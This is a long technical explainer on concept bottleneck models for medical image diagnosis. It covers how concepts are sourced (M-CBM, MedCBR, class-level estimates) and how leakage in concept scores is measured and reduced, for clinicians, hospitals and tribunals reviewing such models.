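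In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, the vision-language models tuned on skin images, MONET and ExpLICD, gave the most accurate results, while systems that used CLIP or its biomedical variant frequently classified melanomas as nevi. The study also replaces the final layer with a language model that produces the diagnosis from the names of the detected concepts. A dermatologist can then correct a concept in plain text, and adding a new one requires no retraining. The best versions with ExpLICD had a balanced accuracy 1.5% to 8% higher than an ordinary CBM on three datasets. The drawback is that the language model has no inspectable weight for a concept such as "blue-white veil".

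A dermatologist could review an automatically generated list of concepts in a few minutes. The label-free CBM that De Santis and colleagues built for skin lesions had only 35. She could improve the list by removing "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show, but she would have to look at the photographs to check whether the remaining concepts were labeled correctly.

### Concepts from the model's own features

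Concepts chosen in advance may not help with the task, or the backbone may be unable to detect them. De Santis and colleagues therefore take concepts from what a black-box model has already learned. Their method, Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), is the one described in the MIT announcement. They tested it on 200 bird species, seven kinds of skin lesion, and the 1,000 everyday categories of ImageNet, a standard test collection.

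#### Splitting the features

Single backbone features often mix unrelated signs, so they make poor concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list of features, a, as another list, h, in which only a few entries are active at a time. It then tries to rebuild the original features from h:

h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + e)

â = W_D h + b

W_E and W_D are tables of weights, b and e are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average, over all training images, of

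‖a − â‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_m)

The first term grows with the error in the rebuilt features â, and the second grows with the total activity in h. For skin lesions, λ was 0.0005. Suppose two versions of h both rebuild a photograph's features with an error of 0.006, but the entries add up to 4 in the first and 20 in the second. The losses are 0.008 and 0.016, so training favours the first.

SAEs usually produce more units than the network has features, because networks seem to learn more concepts than they have features. For skin lesions, however, the team reduced 2,048 features to 512 units, of which about 17 were active for an average photograph. Each unit kept adds to the labelling work.

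Many units never respond to anything, or respond only to a handful of images. The team removed these after checking how much the black box would lose:

recovered loss = 1 − [L(â) − L(a)] / [L(0) − L(a)]

L is the black box's classification loss when its last layer receives the rebuilt features, the original features or only zeros. A value of 100% means the rebuilt features work as well as the originals. The team allowed a drop of about one percentage point, and the pruned SAE for skin lesions still recovered 99.4%. So the remaining units hold almost all the information the classifier uses, though people may not be able to name them.

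#### Naming and labelling with GPT-4.1

For each remaining unit, the team gave GPT-4.1 ten images that activated it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that did not activate it. Half of the non-activating images closely resembled the activating ones, to bring out fine differences. The team asked GPT-4.1 to describe briefly what the unit responded to, without using class names. After merging names with nearly the same meaning, the team had 73 concepts for skin lesions, 278 for birds and 2,648 for ImageNet.

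Some concept names are doubtful. A few minor concepts for nevi refer to skin tone, and De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 read too much into visual artefacts from the highlighting around the mole.

They treat a unit's name as only a hypothesis about what the unit does, so they do not use the SAE's units as the bottleneck. Instead, GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images for each concept, about half of which activated the unit. It views a grid of 25 images at a time, next to a grid of the unit's 25 strongest examples, and marks the concept as present or absent in each image in the first grid.

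The developers then train a new concept layer on these labels while leaving the backbone unchanged. They exclude any image-concept pair that GPT-4.1 has not labelled. Finally, they train a linear classifier on the concept scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They set the penalty so that, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the contributions to a class score.

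#### Accuracy with about five concepts

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, searching all images for every concept | 69.12% | 64.55% | Too costly to run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM, better of two versions | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |

DN-CBM also uses an SAE, but it works only with a CLIP backbone and names each unit after the word whose CLIP vector is closest.

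The M-CBM clearly outperforms the other concept models. Its largest loss against the black box is on skin lesions, the only medical task, where it is 6.6 points less accurate and makes about 100 extra mistakes in a test set of roughly 1,500 photographs. Balanced accuracy fell slightly less, from 75.4% to 70.1%. Neither measure shows how many melanomas the model misses, which a hospital would need to know before accepting the lower accuracy. Using more concepts per decision improves accuracy, which averaged 75.5% on skin lesions over settings from 5 to 30 concepts, but the longer explanations also leave more room for leakage.

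De Santis and colleagues show how four models explained the same melanoma:

| Model | Prediction and confidence | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | Melanoma, 70% | Irregular dark blotches with asymmetric borders (+5.0); no uniform pigmentation (+1.03); blue-white veil (+0.76) |
| Label-free CBM | Vascular lesion, 54% | No dryness or scaling (+1.16); no hair follicles (+1.09) |
| VLG-CBM, searching all images | Melanoma, 45% | "Cancer" (+1.17); redness (+0.75) |
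| DN-CBM | Melanoma, 17% | "Magnesium" (+0.05); "ted" (+0.03) |

The M-CBM's developers picked this example, but the differences are striking. The concept "cancer" is the diagnosis itself rather than a sign of it, and "magnesium" is meaningless here. The M-CBM's explanation is the only one a dermatologist could easily discuss. But the full name of its main concept is "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation". If she agrees about the blotches but finds the borders symmetrical, she can't correct the borders alone, because a single score covers the whole description.

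#### How good the labels are

On test images, the M-CBM's concept scores had an average AUROC of 90.0% for birds, 80.6% for skin lesions and 88.9% for ImageNet. The worst tenth of its skin concepts averaged only 67.0%. VLG-CBM scored 62.0% for birds and 73.4% for skin lesions on its own concepts. But the M-CBM's test labels also came from GPT-4.1, so the 80.6% for skin lesions measures agreement with GPT-4.1, and a dermatologist might disagree with both the model and GPT-4.1.

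The team had no expert labels for these skin concepts. They did compare GPT-4.1 with human labels for 293 bird attributes:

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Concept name, 25 images at a time | 65.9% |
| Name and reference images, 25 images at a time | 69.5% |
| Name and reference images, one image at a time | 74.0% |

Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels, since each was given by a single crowd worker without expertise in birds. Still, most people find a red belly easier to recognise than an atypical pigment network, so the results for skin images may well be worse.

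The researchers also tested whether bad reference images mislead GPT-4.1. They replaced 5 of the 25 reference images with images of a different concept and added one image of that other concept to each batch. GPT-4.1 wrongly marked 23.2% of the added images as showing the original concept, compared with 19.8% of ordinary images that lacked it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test had only one added image for each attribute, so it could have missed a modest effect.

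#### What it costs

Naming a concept cost about $0.02 and labelling its images $0.14, or roughly $12 for all 73 skin concepts. Labelling images one at a time costs 25 times as much. De Santis and colleagues consider that impractical for most applications, since it would raise the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. For the skin concepts, it would cost about $256, which is a small price for better labels in a medical product.

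The method also takes engineers' time, because no single SAE configuration worked for every collection and the team had to inspect samples of units by eye. It requires sending photographs to OpenAI, which a hospital may not be allowed to do with patients' images. When the open model InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1, accuracy on skin lesions fell to 67.3% and the list shrank to 38 concepts, because InternVL3.5 gave many units similar, generic names.

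#### Reversing an error

In one test photograph, the M-CBM wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. When the researchers set that concept's score to zero, the prediction changed to the correct class. The developers rescale each concept's scores to average zero, so a score of zero treats the photograph as average for that concept, not as lacking the nests.

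The test shows which concept tipped the decision. It doesn't show what in the photograph the concept layer mistook for nests.

### The converted model is a different model

An M-CBM shares its backbone with the original classifier, but its concept layer and final classifier are new. De Santis and colleagues describe it as an interpretable approximation of the black box. On skin lesions, the 6.6-point gap in accuracy means the two models classified at least 6.6% of the test photographs differently. Even when both predict "nevus", they may weigh the features differently, since the new concept layer was trained on GPT-4.1's labels and the original classifier was not.

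If a hospital uses the M-CBM to make predictions, the concept scores determine the output, but the hospital must accept lower accuracy. If it keeps the black box and uses the M-CBM only to explain it, Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies. Suppose the original classifier missed the melanoma and an expert later builds an M-CBM for the tribunal. The expert could use its concepts to decide what to test in the original classifier, for instance by erasing them from that classifier's features, but they would not be a record of why it classified the lesion as a nevus.

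The expert would also need the vendor's backbone and a large set of suitable images, ideally the original training set.

### What the features leave out

Taking concepts from the backbone doesn't guarantee that the ones doctors want will be among them. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 units on CLIP's features for ImageNet. The SAE lacked 27% to 45% of the ImageNet-related concepts they looked for, depending on the concept list. To test whether the units were steerable, they gave a vision-language model a blank white image, turned up one unit, and checked whether the model's one-word description matched the unit's name. Only 19% of units scored above average both on this test and on how well a name fitted them.

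To fix this, they remove the weakest units and train new ones for concepts the user specifies. A dermatologist could in principle add "blue-white veil" this way, but the experiments used everyday images. Someone would still need to show that the new unit recognises this feature.

Gong and colleagues also extract concepts from CLIP with an SAE. One AI model describes the images that activate a unit, and another summarises the descriptions and rates the resulting concepts. An algorithm then picks a set of concepts that can rebuild the image features with as little error as possible. On a skin-lesion collection, the resulting classifier was 81.4% accurate, compared with 83.2% for a linear probe. But its concepts were vague, and "Mix of brown, black, gray colors" was the leading one for both a basal cell carcinoma and a nevus. The researchers acknowledge that general AI models may struggle to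 describe skin tumours in the proper terms. The 39 volunteers who rated the explanations saw everyday objects, food, actions, birds and flowers, so their ratings can't be used to judge the skin-lesion explanations.

Gong and colleagues also ask the rating model to give low scores to shortcuts, such as concepts that describe the background. This is sensible when building a new classifier, but an auditor checking whether the old one relied on rulers should leave this filter out, because it could remove the concept she is looking for.

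Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a trained classifier into a concept bottleneck model without CLIP or concept labels, and report results for more than 40 classifiers. To avoid long concept lists, *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a pool of SAE concepts and repeatedly adds the one that best accounts for the remaining disagreements with a black-box model. Easy images then need only the first few concepts, while harder ones need more. A clinic using this method would have to record how many concepts the model used for each patient.

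### Concepts from clinical guidelines

Radiologists already have a standard vocabulary for breast scans, called BI-RADS. It covers signs such as "spiculated margin" (a mass with spikes radiating from its edge) and links combinations of signs to categories of cancer risk. Harmanani and colleagues based their system, MedCBR, on BI-RADS.

This route still needs expert labels. A radiologist annotated 15 BI-RADS concepts for the lesions in a collection of 1,875 ultrasound images from 1,064 patients. A vision-language model then wrote a short report for each training image, based on the image, the radiologist's labels and guideline text that ChatGPT had paraphrased. A radiologist checked the reports. The developers trained MedCBR to do three things at once, with λ, μ and ν setting the importance of each:

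loss = λ × (image–report matching) + μ × (diagnosis) + ν × (concepts)

When MedCBR is in use, a separate language model receives the predicted diagnosis, the predicted concepts and the guideline, and writes an explanation.

MedCBR's AUROC was 94.2% for ultrasound and 84.0% for mammograms, slightly above the best ordinary network in the comparison (93.5% and 82.4%). However, the model predicts the diagnosis and the concepts separately from the same image features, so correcting a concept such as "spiculated margin" would not change the predicted diagnosis. When the researchers forced the diagnosis to go through the concepts, AUROC fell to 92.0% and 83.1%. That loss may be worth accepting for a hospital that wants doctors to be able to correct the model.

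The written explanation needs even more caution, because the prompt tells the language model to assume that the diagnosis is correct. The model therefore justifies whatever MedCBR predicted. In one mammogram, MedCBR detected a regular shape, which favours a benign lesion, but wrongly predicted cancer. The language model then wrote that the shape did not rule out malignancy.

A radiologist rated the explanations for 20 cases without knowing the true diagnoses. For ultrasound, MedCBR scored 95.4% for interpreting single concepts correctly and 98.3% for combining them coherently. Qwen2.5VL, a general vision-language model, scored 100% on both but detected only 30% of the cancers and recognised none of the benign lesions. An explanation can follow the guideline perfectly and still describe findings not in the image, so a tribunal should not treat a well-written clinical explanation as evidence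 that the model analysed the lesion properly.

### Class-level estimates

An expert who can't label thousands of photographs may still be able to say how often each sign appears in each disease. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues train a concept detector from such estimates, which can also come from existing data or a language model. For PH2, the estimate for an atypical pigment network in melanomas was 0.97. During training, the system gives each melanoma photograph a random provisional label, which is "present" with a probability of 0.97. It also applies a penalty if the detector's average predictions for melanomas drift away from the estimates:

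penalty = Σ P × ln(P / P̄)

P is the estimate for a concept, P̄ is the detector's average prediction, and the sum runs over concepts that exclude each other. Suppose a network can only be atypical or typical, with estimates of 0.97 and 0.03. If the detector averages 0.5 for each, the penalty is 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.5) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.5), or about 0.56. It falls to zero when the averages match the estimates.

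On PH2, this detector reached a concept F1 score of 69.0%, close to the 75.4% for full expert labels. But a CBM built on its scores had an F1 of 45.2% for diagnosis, compared with 77.1% for a CBM trained on full labels and 95.0% for a black box. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the collection and poor detection of signs that matter for melanoma, such as irregular dots and globules. A different design, which queries the most informative concepts first and can skip unreliable ones, reached 87.5%.

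The estimates also tie each concept closely to the diagnosis. If the estimated share of melanomas with an atypical network is 0.97, the detector can do well by reporting one whenever a mole looks like a melanoma for any reason. It would then be wrong about the 3% of melanomas without an atypical network, and a dermatologist reading the score would learn little beyond the diagnosis.

### Choosing a source

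| Source of concepts | Cost | Vocabulary clinicians accept | Fit to the task | Who can certify the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label every image | Highest | Yes | Good if the list is complete | The experts who made them |
| Language model proposes, vision-language model scores | Low | Only after an expert edits the list | Good for birds, poor for breast scans | Nobody, until an expert checks a sample |
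| The model's own features (M-CBM) | About $12 in fees for 73 skin concepts, plus engineers' time | Partly; some names are vague or combine several signs | Best of the automated methods compared on skin lesions, but below the black box | Nobody, until an expert checks a sample |
| Guideline concepts (MedCBR) | High, because a radiologist labels the lesions | Yes | Accurate, but the diagnosis bypasses the concepts | The radiologist |
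| Class-level estimates | As little as one consultation | Yes, if clinicians choose the signs | Uneven in a small test | An expert can certify the estimates, but not the label of any one image |

A hospital can combine these methods. For a melanoma model, it could start with the signs dermatologists already use, then run a sparse autoencoder to find out what else the backbone responds to. GPT-4.1 or a dermatology model could label the images, and a dermatologist could check 50 labels for each concept. For 73 concepts, that is 3,650 yes-or-no decisions, or about five hours at five seconds each. The dermatologist should split any name that combines several signs and drop concepts whose labels she often rejects. The hospital should keep her decisions, with her name and the version of the concept list, so that a tribunal can question her about what "blue-white veil" meant when the developers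 trained the model.

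## Checking concept scores for hidden information

Checking the labels for "blue-white veil" shows a dermatologist what the developers meant by the term, but not what information the finished model's veil score contains. Even if the score agrees with her on every photograph, it can also carry information about something else, including the diagnosis itself. This problem is called leakage. Unless someone has tested for leakage, a tribunal can't treat a list of concept scores as the model's reasons.

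### A correct score that gives away the diagnosis

In a typical concept bottleneck model (CBM), each concept gets a score between 0 and 1, and people read anything above 0.5 as "present". A dermatologist would therefore take scores of 0.55 and 0.95 to mean the same thing, that the mole has a veil. But the predictor receives the exact numbers and can learn to treat them differently.

Suppose a model has only this one concept, and a hospital tests it on 50 melanomas and 50 nevi:

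| Moles | Veil, according to the dermatologist | Model's veil score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 melanomas | Present | 0.95 |
| 10 nevi | Present | 0.55 |
| 10 melanomas | Absent | 0.05 |
| 40 nevi | Absent | 0.05 |

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the detector is right about the veil in all 100 moles. A predictor given only the presence or absence of a veil could classify at most 80 moles correctly, by calling the veiled ones melanomas and the rest nevi. This model's predictor can use a cut-off of 0.75 instead, so that it outputs "nevus" for the ten veiled nevi as well and is right for 90 moles. Something other than the presence of a veil must account for the extra ten, perhaps the texture of the surrounding skin or the lack of a ruler, but the explanation shows only "veil 0.55".

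Accurate corrections can then make the output wrong. Suppose a dermatologist examines one of the veiled nevi, confirms the veil and changes the score from 0.55 to 1.0. The score is now above 0.75, so the output, which was correct, changes to "melanoma".

A score of 0.55 can also reflect real uncertainty, for instance because hair covers part of the mole. Or the veils in nevi may be fainter. If the label records only "present" or "absent", a strict definition counts even this faintness as leakage. A dermatologist would probably object to it less than to a score influenced by a ruler in the photo.

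### Measuring leakage in bits

Researchers define leakage through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They measure uncertainty as entropy, H. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An even chance gives 1 bit and certainty gives 0. The mutual information between A and B is the uncertainty about B minus the average uncertainty that remains once A is known:

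I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

In the example, half the moles are melanomas, so the diagnosis starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Melanomas make up 80% of the veiled moles and 20% of the others, so the dermatologist's label leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty in both cases and provides 0.28 bits about the diagnosis. The model's score leaves no uncertainty about the 50 veiled moles and 0.72 bits about the other 50, an average of 0.36 bits, so it provides 0.64 bits. The score therefore contains 0.36 bits about the diagnosis that the label doesn't provide.

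Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage, following Parisini and colleagues (2025) and others. Here Cᵢ is the true label for concept i, Ĉᵢ is what the model passes on for that concept, and Y is the diagnosis:

task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Task leakage means the score contains more information about the diagnosis than the concept itself would. The example shows task leakage, since 0.64 is greater than 0.28. Leakage between concepts means the score for one concept contains more information about another concept than the two concepts share. Veils and irregular pigment networks may well occur together, and a faithful veil score would reflect that. But if the veil score rises whenever the network is irregular, even on moles with no veil, it partly measures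 the network. A dermatologist who overwrites the veil score would then also erase information about the network.

### How researchers established the problem

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that learned concept scores encode information beyond the concepts their developers defined. They also found that the natural remedies do not fully prevent this leakage, and concluded that it makes interpretations of the final prediction misleading.

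*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports that developers are tempted to train the predictor on the detector's probabilities because it then gives better final answers than one trained on the true concept labels. Doing so corrupts the concept scores, making them less accurate and harder to correct usefully. The paper names an insufficient set of concepts as one cause. If the list lacks a sign that helps to identify melanomas, training tends to encode that sign in the exact values of the other scores, which pass it to the predictor.

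#### Concepts with meaningless names

Models with meaningless concepts provide striking evidence of hidden information. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier findings that random words used as concepts can match the accuracy of concepts chosen by people or language models. This happens when there are at least about half as many concepts as the backbone has features, and the final layer is allowed to use all of them.

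A little algebra shows how. Suppose a backbone has two features, f₁ and f₂, and the black box calculates its melanoma score as 2f₁ + f₂. A developer adds two meaningless concepts:

pizza = f₁ + f₂

violin = f₁ − f₂

A linear predictor can recover the original score exactly, because 1.5 × pizza + 0.5 × violin = 2f₁ + f₂. The explanation would then attribute the melanoma score mostly to pizza, even though the arithmetic is correct and accuracy is unchanged. The same can happen with 512 random combinations of 512 features, whatever names the developer gives the combinations.

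Limiting the number of concepts per decision should prevent this, since a predictor restricted to a few combinations usually can't rebuild all the features. De Santis and colleagues tested whether it does, using photographs of 200 bird species. They replaced every concept name with "bird" followed by a random word, such as "bird pizza", so that the labelling models would find at least some matches.

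VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to label the images, came close to black-box accuracy with these names while using only one or two concepts per prediction. This was possible because the original version's labels reveal the class, as described earlier, so a detector for "bird pizza" can become a detector for one species. One such concept is enough for a correct prediction, so limiting the number of concepts does not detect the hidden class information.

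When the researchers had the detector search all images for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially for both random words and real concepts. Their own M-CBM did clearly better with real concepts than with random words when it used three to five concepts per decision, but this advantage disappeared from about ten concepts upwards. Even with few concepts, models trained on random words were far more accurate than chance.

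The experiment covered only birds, so the M-CBM for skin lesions has no such control. De Santis and colleagues suspect that their bird and skin datasets may be more prone to leakage than ImageNet, because separating a few similar classes may take less information. The experiment is therefore worth repeating on skin lesions before anyone relies on the skin model's explanations.

### Tests a reviewer can run

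#### Repeating the training with random concepts

A hospital can ask the vendor to retrain the model with meaningless concept names and report both accuracies. If the model scores 73% with the real names and 71% with the meaningless ones, the meaning of the concepts contributes very little to accuracy, and the explanations deserve little weight. If it scores only 40% with the meaningless names, the meaning contributes substantially to accuracy.

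This control suits models whose labels come from other AI models, because a labelling model will produce answers for any phrase. It can overstate leakage slightly, since an object detector given the word "pizza" may consistently pick out round, orange things, which is a real visual feature despite the wrong label. It also tests the whole training procedure rather than the finished model, so it can't show whether a particular score, such as the one for veils, contains hidden information.

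#### Rounding the scores

If the hidden information lies in the difference between 0.55 and 0.95, rounding every score to 0 or 1 should remove it. In the example with 100 moles, rounding lowers the number of correct answers from 90 back to 80. Havasi and colleagues proposed CBMs whose predictor only ever receives 0s and 1s.

A reviewer can also apply the test to one decision, which makes it useful to a tribunal. Take the invented three-concept model from earlier, with weights of 2.0 for an irregular network, 3.0 for a veil and −1.5 for symmetry, and a constant of −1.0. Suppose its record for the missed melanoma reads:

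| Concept | Recorded score | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular pigment network | 0.55 | 1 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.05 | 0 |
| Symmetry | 0.45 | 0 |
| Sum, with weights and constant | −0.425 | 1.0 |
| Probability of melanoma | 40% | 73% |

The expert looks at the photograph and agrees with all three rounded values: the network is irregular, there is no veil, and the mole is asymmetrical. Together, these values point to melanoma, but the model's output was "nevus". The output depended on how far each score was from 0 or 1, and the concept names don't explain that.

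Rounding removes genuine uncertainty as well as leaked information. The detector may have given 0.55 because the network was hard to see, and discarding that uncertainty will sometimes make the model less accurate. A drop in accuracy after rounding is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove leakage.

A model may leak information even without a drop. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even with scores of 0 and 1, though less of it. Rounded scores can leak information through their errors. If a detector wrongly reports a veil on many melanomas but hardly any nevi, those errors carry information about the diagnosis. A reviewer should compare the concept error rates for melanomas with those for nevi.

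#### Correcting more and more concepts

An intervention curve shows how a model's accuracy changes as experts replace more of its scores with true values. In a sound model, accuracy should rise. A falling curve is a warning because it means correct information makes the model's answers worse, as it did for the veiled nevi.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) found that standard concept bottleneck models can make more mistakes after someone corrects several concepts, which they attribute to leaked information. On a set of animal photographs where all the models leaked very little, their error curves were nearly identical.

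The reviewer has to know what number the software enters when a doctor marks a concept as "present". Many predictors take raw scores with no upper limit, so no value stands for certainty. As Almudévar and colleagues explain, developers usually substitute the 95th percentile of the scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". In the example, the 95th percentile is 0.95, a value that only melanomas received, so entering "veil present" would also indicate melanoma to the predictor.

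A rising curve doesn't rule out leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that several leaky designs respond to corrections at least as well as a CBM with hardly any leakage. The curve measures whether the model uses the named concepts sensibly, and a model can do that while also using unnamed ones.

Its end point is more informative. Once all the concepts have their true values, the accuracy of a predictor trained only on true labels gives a ceiling for what can be predicted from the concept list. In the example, that ceiling is 80%, so a model that scores 90% using its own concept predictions must be drawing on other information. The comparison is easy if the hospital has expert labels, because it only requires training a small predictor on a table of 0s and 1s. But that predictor has to be good, or the estimated ceiling will be too low and suggest leakage where there is none.

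#### Estimating the two kinds of leakage

Parisini and colleagues proposed two measures, one for task leakage and one for leakage between concepts. These quantify the two inequalities above, so a reviewer can find out which concept score leaks and whether it leaks information about the task or another concept. For the veil in the example, the difference is 0.36 bits of task leakage. A large value between "veil" and "irregular network" would be a sign that she can't correct the two separately.

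Simple differences can hide something. Suppose a poor detector misses many veils and so loses 0.3 bits that a correct veil label would supply about the diagnosis, while its scores pick up 0.3 bits from rulers. The two amounts cancel and the difference is zero. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this by measuring what the scores add once the true labels, C, are already known:

leakage = I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

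To estimate the hidden information, a reviewer trains one classifier to predict the diagnosis from the true concept labels and another to predict it from both the labels and the model's concept scores. She compares their average losses on photographs she held back from training. If adding the scores reduces the loss, the scores contain information about the diagnosis that the labels lack. In the example, the loss would be 0.72 bits without the scores and 0.36 bits with them.

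Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control how much information leaked. They varied the number of cases from 500 to 10,000 and set 30 levels of leakage for each configuration. The estimates generally fell as the real leakage fell, but some were so noisy that they came out negative, which is impossible for a true quantity of information. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. The classifiers' probabilities also have to be realistic, so the researchers adjusted each classifier's confidence before comparing losses.

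A hospital with a few hundred labelled images of moles should therefore repeat the leakage estimate on different splits of the data and report how much the results vary. The estimate also requires expert labels, which many recent concept bottleneck models lack. If GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, the estimate will include labelling errors as well as leakage.

The same approach works for a suspected shortcut. The reviewer can train one classifier to guess from the dermatologist's labels whether a photograph contains a ruler, and another to guess it from the labels plus the concept scores. Almudévar and colleagues calculate the result as a share of the original uncertainty. With N for the ruler,

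uncertainty reduction = [H(N | C) − H(N | C, Ĉ)] / H(N)

If the scores remove 20% of the uncertainty about whether a photograph contains a ruler, information about rulers has reached the bottleneck. The predictor may not use that information, but the auditor can test this by adding rulers to photographs and seeing whether its predictions change.

#### Counting contributing concepts

De Santis and colleagues control leakage with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For one image and one class, the contribution u of a concept is the size of its score multiplied by its weight, ignoring the sign. The reviewer sorts the contributions from largest to smallest and counts how many she needs to reach a share τ of the total, usually 95%. NCC is the average of that count over all images and classes:

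NCC = average of the smallest κ for which u₍₁₎ + u₍₂₎ + … + u₍κ₎ ≥ τ × (sum of all contributions)

Suppose six concepts contribute 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The total is 4.0, and 95% of that is 3.8. The running totals are 2.0, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.8, so it takes four concepts to reach 95%.

NCC generalises an older measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), which counts the non-zero weights for each class. In the same example, NEC would be six. NEC limits the total number of concepts a model can use. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the limit is 15. NCC allows more concepts in total, as long as each decision depends on only a few. The M-CBM for skin lesions used 47 concepts at an NCC of 5. At an NEC of 5, it used 29 and its accuracy was about three points lower.

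A low NCC makes explanations short, which helps a dermatologist who has to read them, and it prevents a predictor from building its answer from hundreds of small contributions. But NCC does not measure what information a score contains. VLG-CBM with random words had an NCC of about 1.5 and was still effectively a black box, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that controlling NCC doesn't eliminate leakage.

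The 5% that the count leaves out can also change the output. Suppose the six contributions above have signs, +2.0, −1.0, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, and the constant is −0.1. The four largest and the constant add up to +0.1, which would give "melanoma". Including the last two brings the sum to −0.1, so the model's output is "nevus". An explanation that listed only the four main concepts would therefore support an output the model didn't give. Explanations should also show the sum of the remaining contributions, as the examples from De Santis and colleagues do. Since NCC is an average, the hospital should ask how many concepts the most complicated decisions needed.

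### Forcing the scores to carry less

Almudévar and colleagues think the problem comes from how developers train CBMs. Training requires each concept to be predictable from its score, but it allows the score to contain other information too. In principle, a single score could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the training objective, as long as it revealed whether there was a veil. On this view, nothing in a standard CBM's training objective enforces the bottleneck.

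Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty for the extra information:

penalty = γ × I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

X is the photograph, Zⱼ is the raw score for concept j, and γ sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty is zero if the photograph provides no further information about the score once the label is known. In practice, the developers choose a target score for each label, 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and penalise the squared distance from it. If a veiled nevus has a raw score of 1.5 and a veiled melanoma has 3.5, their squared distances are 2.25 and 0.25. Training pulls both scores towards 3, which shrinks the difference that revealed the diagnosis. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small remaining differences harder to exploit.

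The researchers tested this on five image collections. Two showed objects with known properties, such as colour, size and orientation, where they could choose concepts that gave little information about the answer. The other three showed everyday subjects, birds and animals. The table gives the results for one of the object collections and for the birds. "Hidden information" is the average reduction in uncertainty about properties that were relevant to the task but missing from the list of concepts.

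| Model | Shapes: accuracy | Shapes: hidden information | Birds: accuracy | Birds: hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 45.5% | 77.4% | 3.8% |
| Standard CBM | 100% | 18.1% | 77.6% | 3.8% |
| Autoregressive CBM, which passes on only 0s and 1s | 29.7% | 18.4% | 75.5% | 3.9% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 100% | 2.5% | 78.3% | 3.4% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 30.1% | 0.0% | 73.5% | 2.4% |

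The standard CBM identified every object's shape correctly, even though its listed concepts were poor predictors of shape. When the predictor could use only 0s and 1s as concept scores, accuracy fell to about 30%. Most of the standard CBM's success must therefore have come from leakage, and its explanations would have attributed its answers to concepts that were almost irrelevant.

The minimal CBM with a weak penalty also shows that these tests can miss hidden information. Its scores revealed very little about the missing properties the researchers measured, but the model still got every shape right, so the scores must have carried the shape in some form those measurements didn't cover. Similarly, a reviewer who finds no trace of rulers in the concept scores can't conclude that the scores contain no other hidden information.

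The result was milder for photographs of birds, where the strong penalty lowered accuracy by about four points and reduced the hidden information by roughly a third. For images of everyday subjects, the penalty hardly reduced the hidden information, from 18.5% to 17.6%, and the researchers concede that complete removal is difficult for such varied images. None of the five collections contained medical images.

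Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy should not count against their method, because the models detect the concepts about equally well and only stop using information that is not on the list. This describes the models correctly, but the lower accuracy still matters to a patient whose melanoma is missed because the list was too short.

### The case for leaving some leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embeddings, starts from that patient's complaint. Complete lists of concepts are rare because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every sign a task will need. A model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. If developers want both named concepts and good predictions, some information has to reach the predictor outside those concepts, and the sensible aim is to control that information.

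Leakage is benign, on this account, if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part C̄ᵢ that a doctor's correction changes and a leftover part Rᵢ that it does not. With R for all the leftovers together,

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Sufficiency means that the leftovers hold everything in the photograph that matters for the diagnosis but isn't on the list. Localisation means that the veil affects the diagnosis only through the part that a doctor changes when she corrects the veil. Under these conditions, a correction shouldn't destroy other information.

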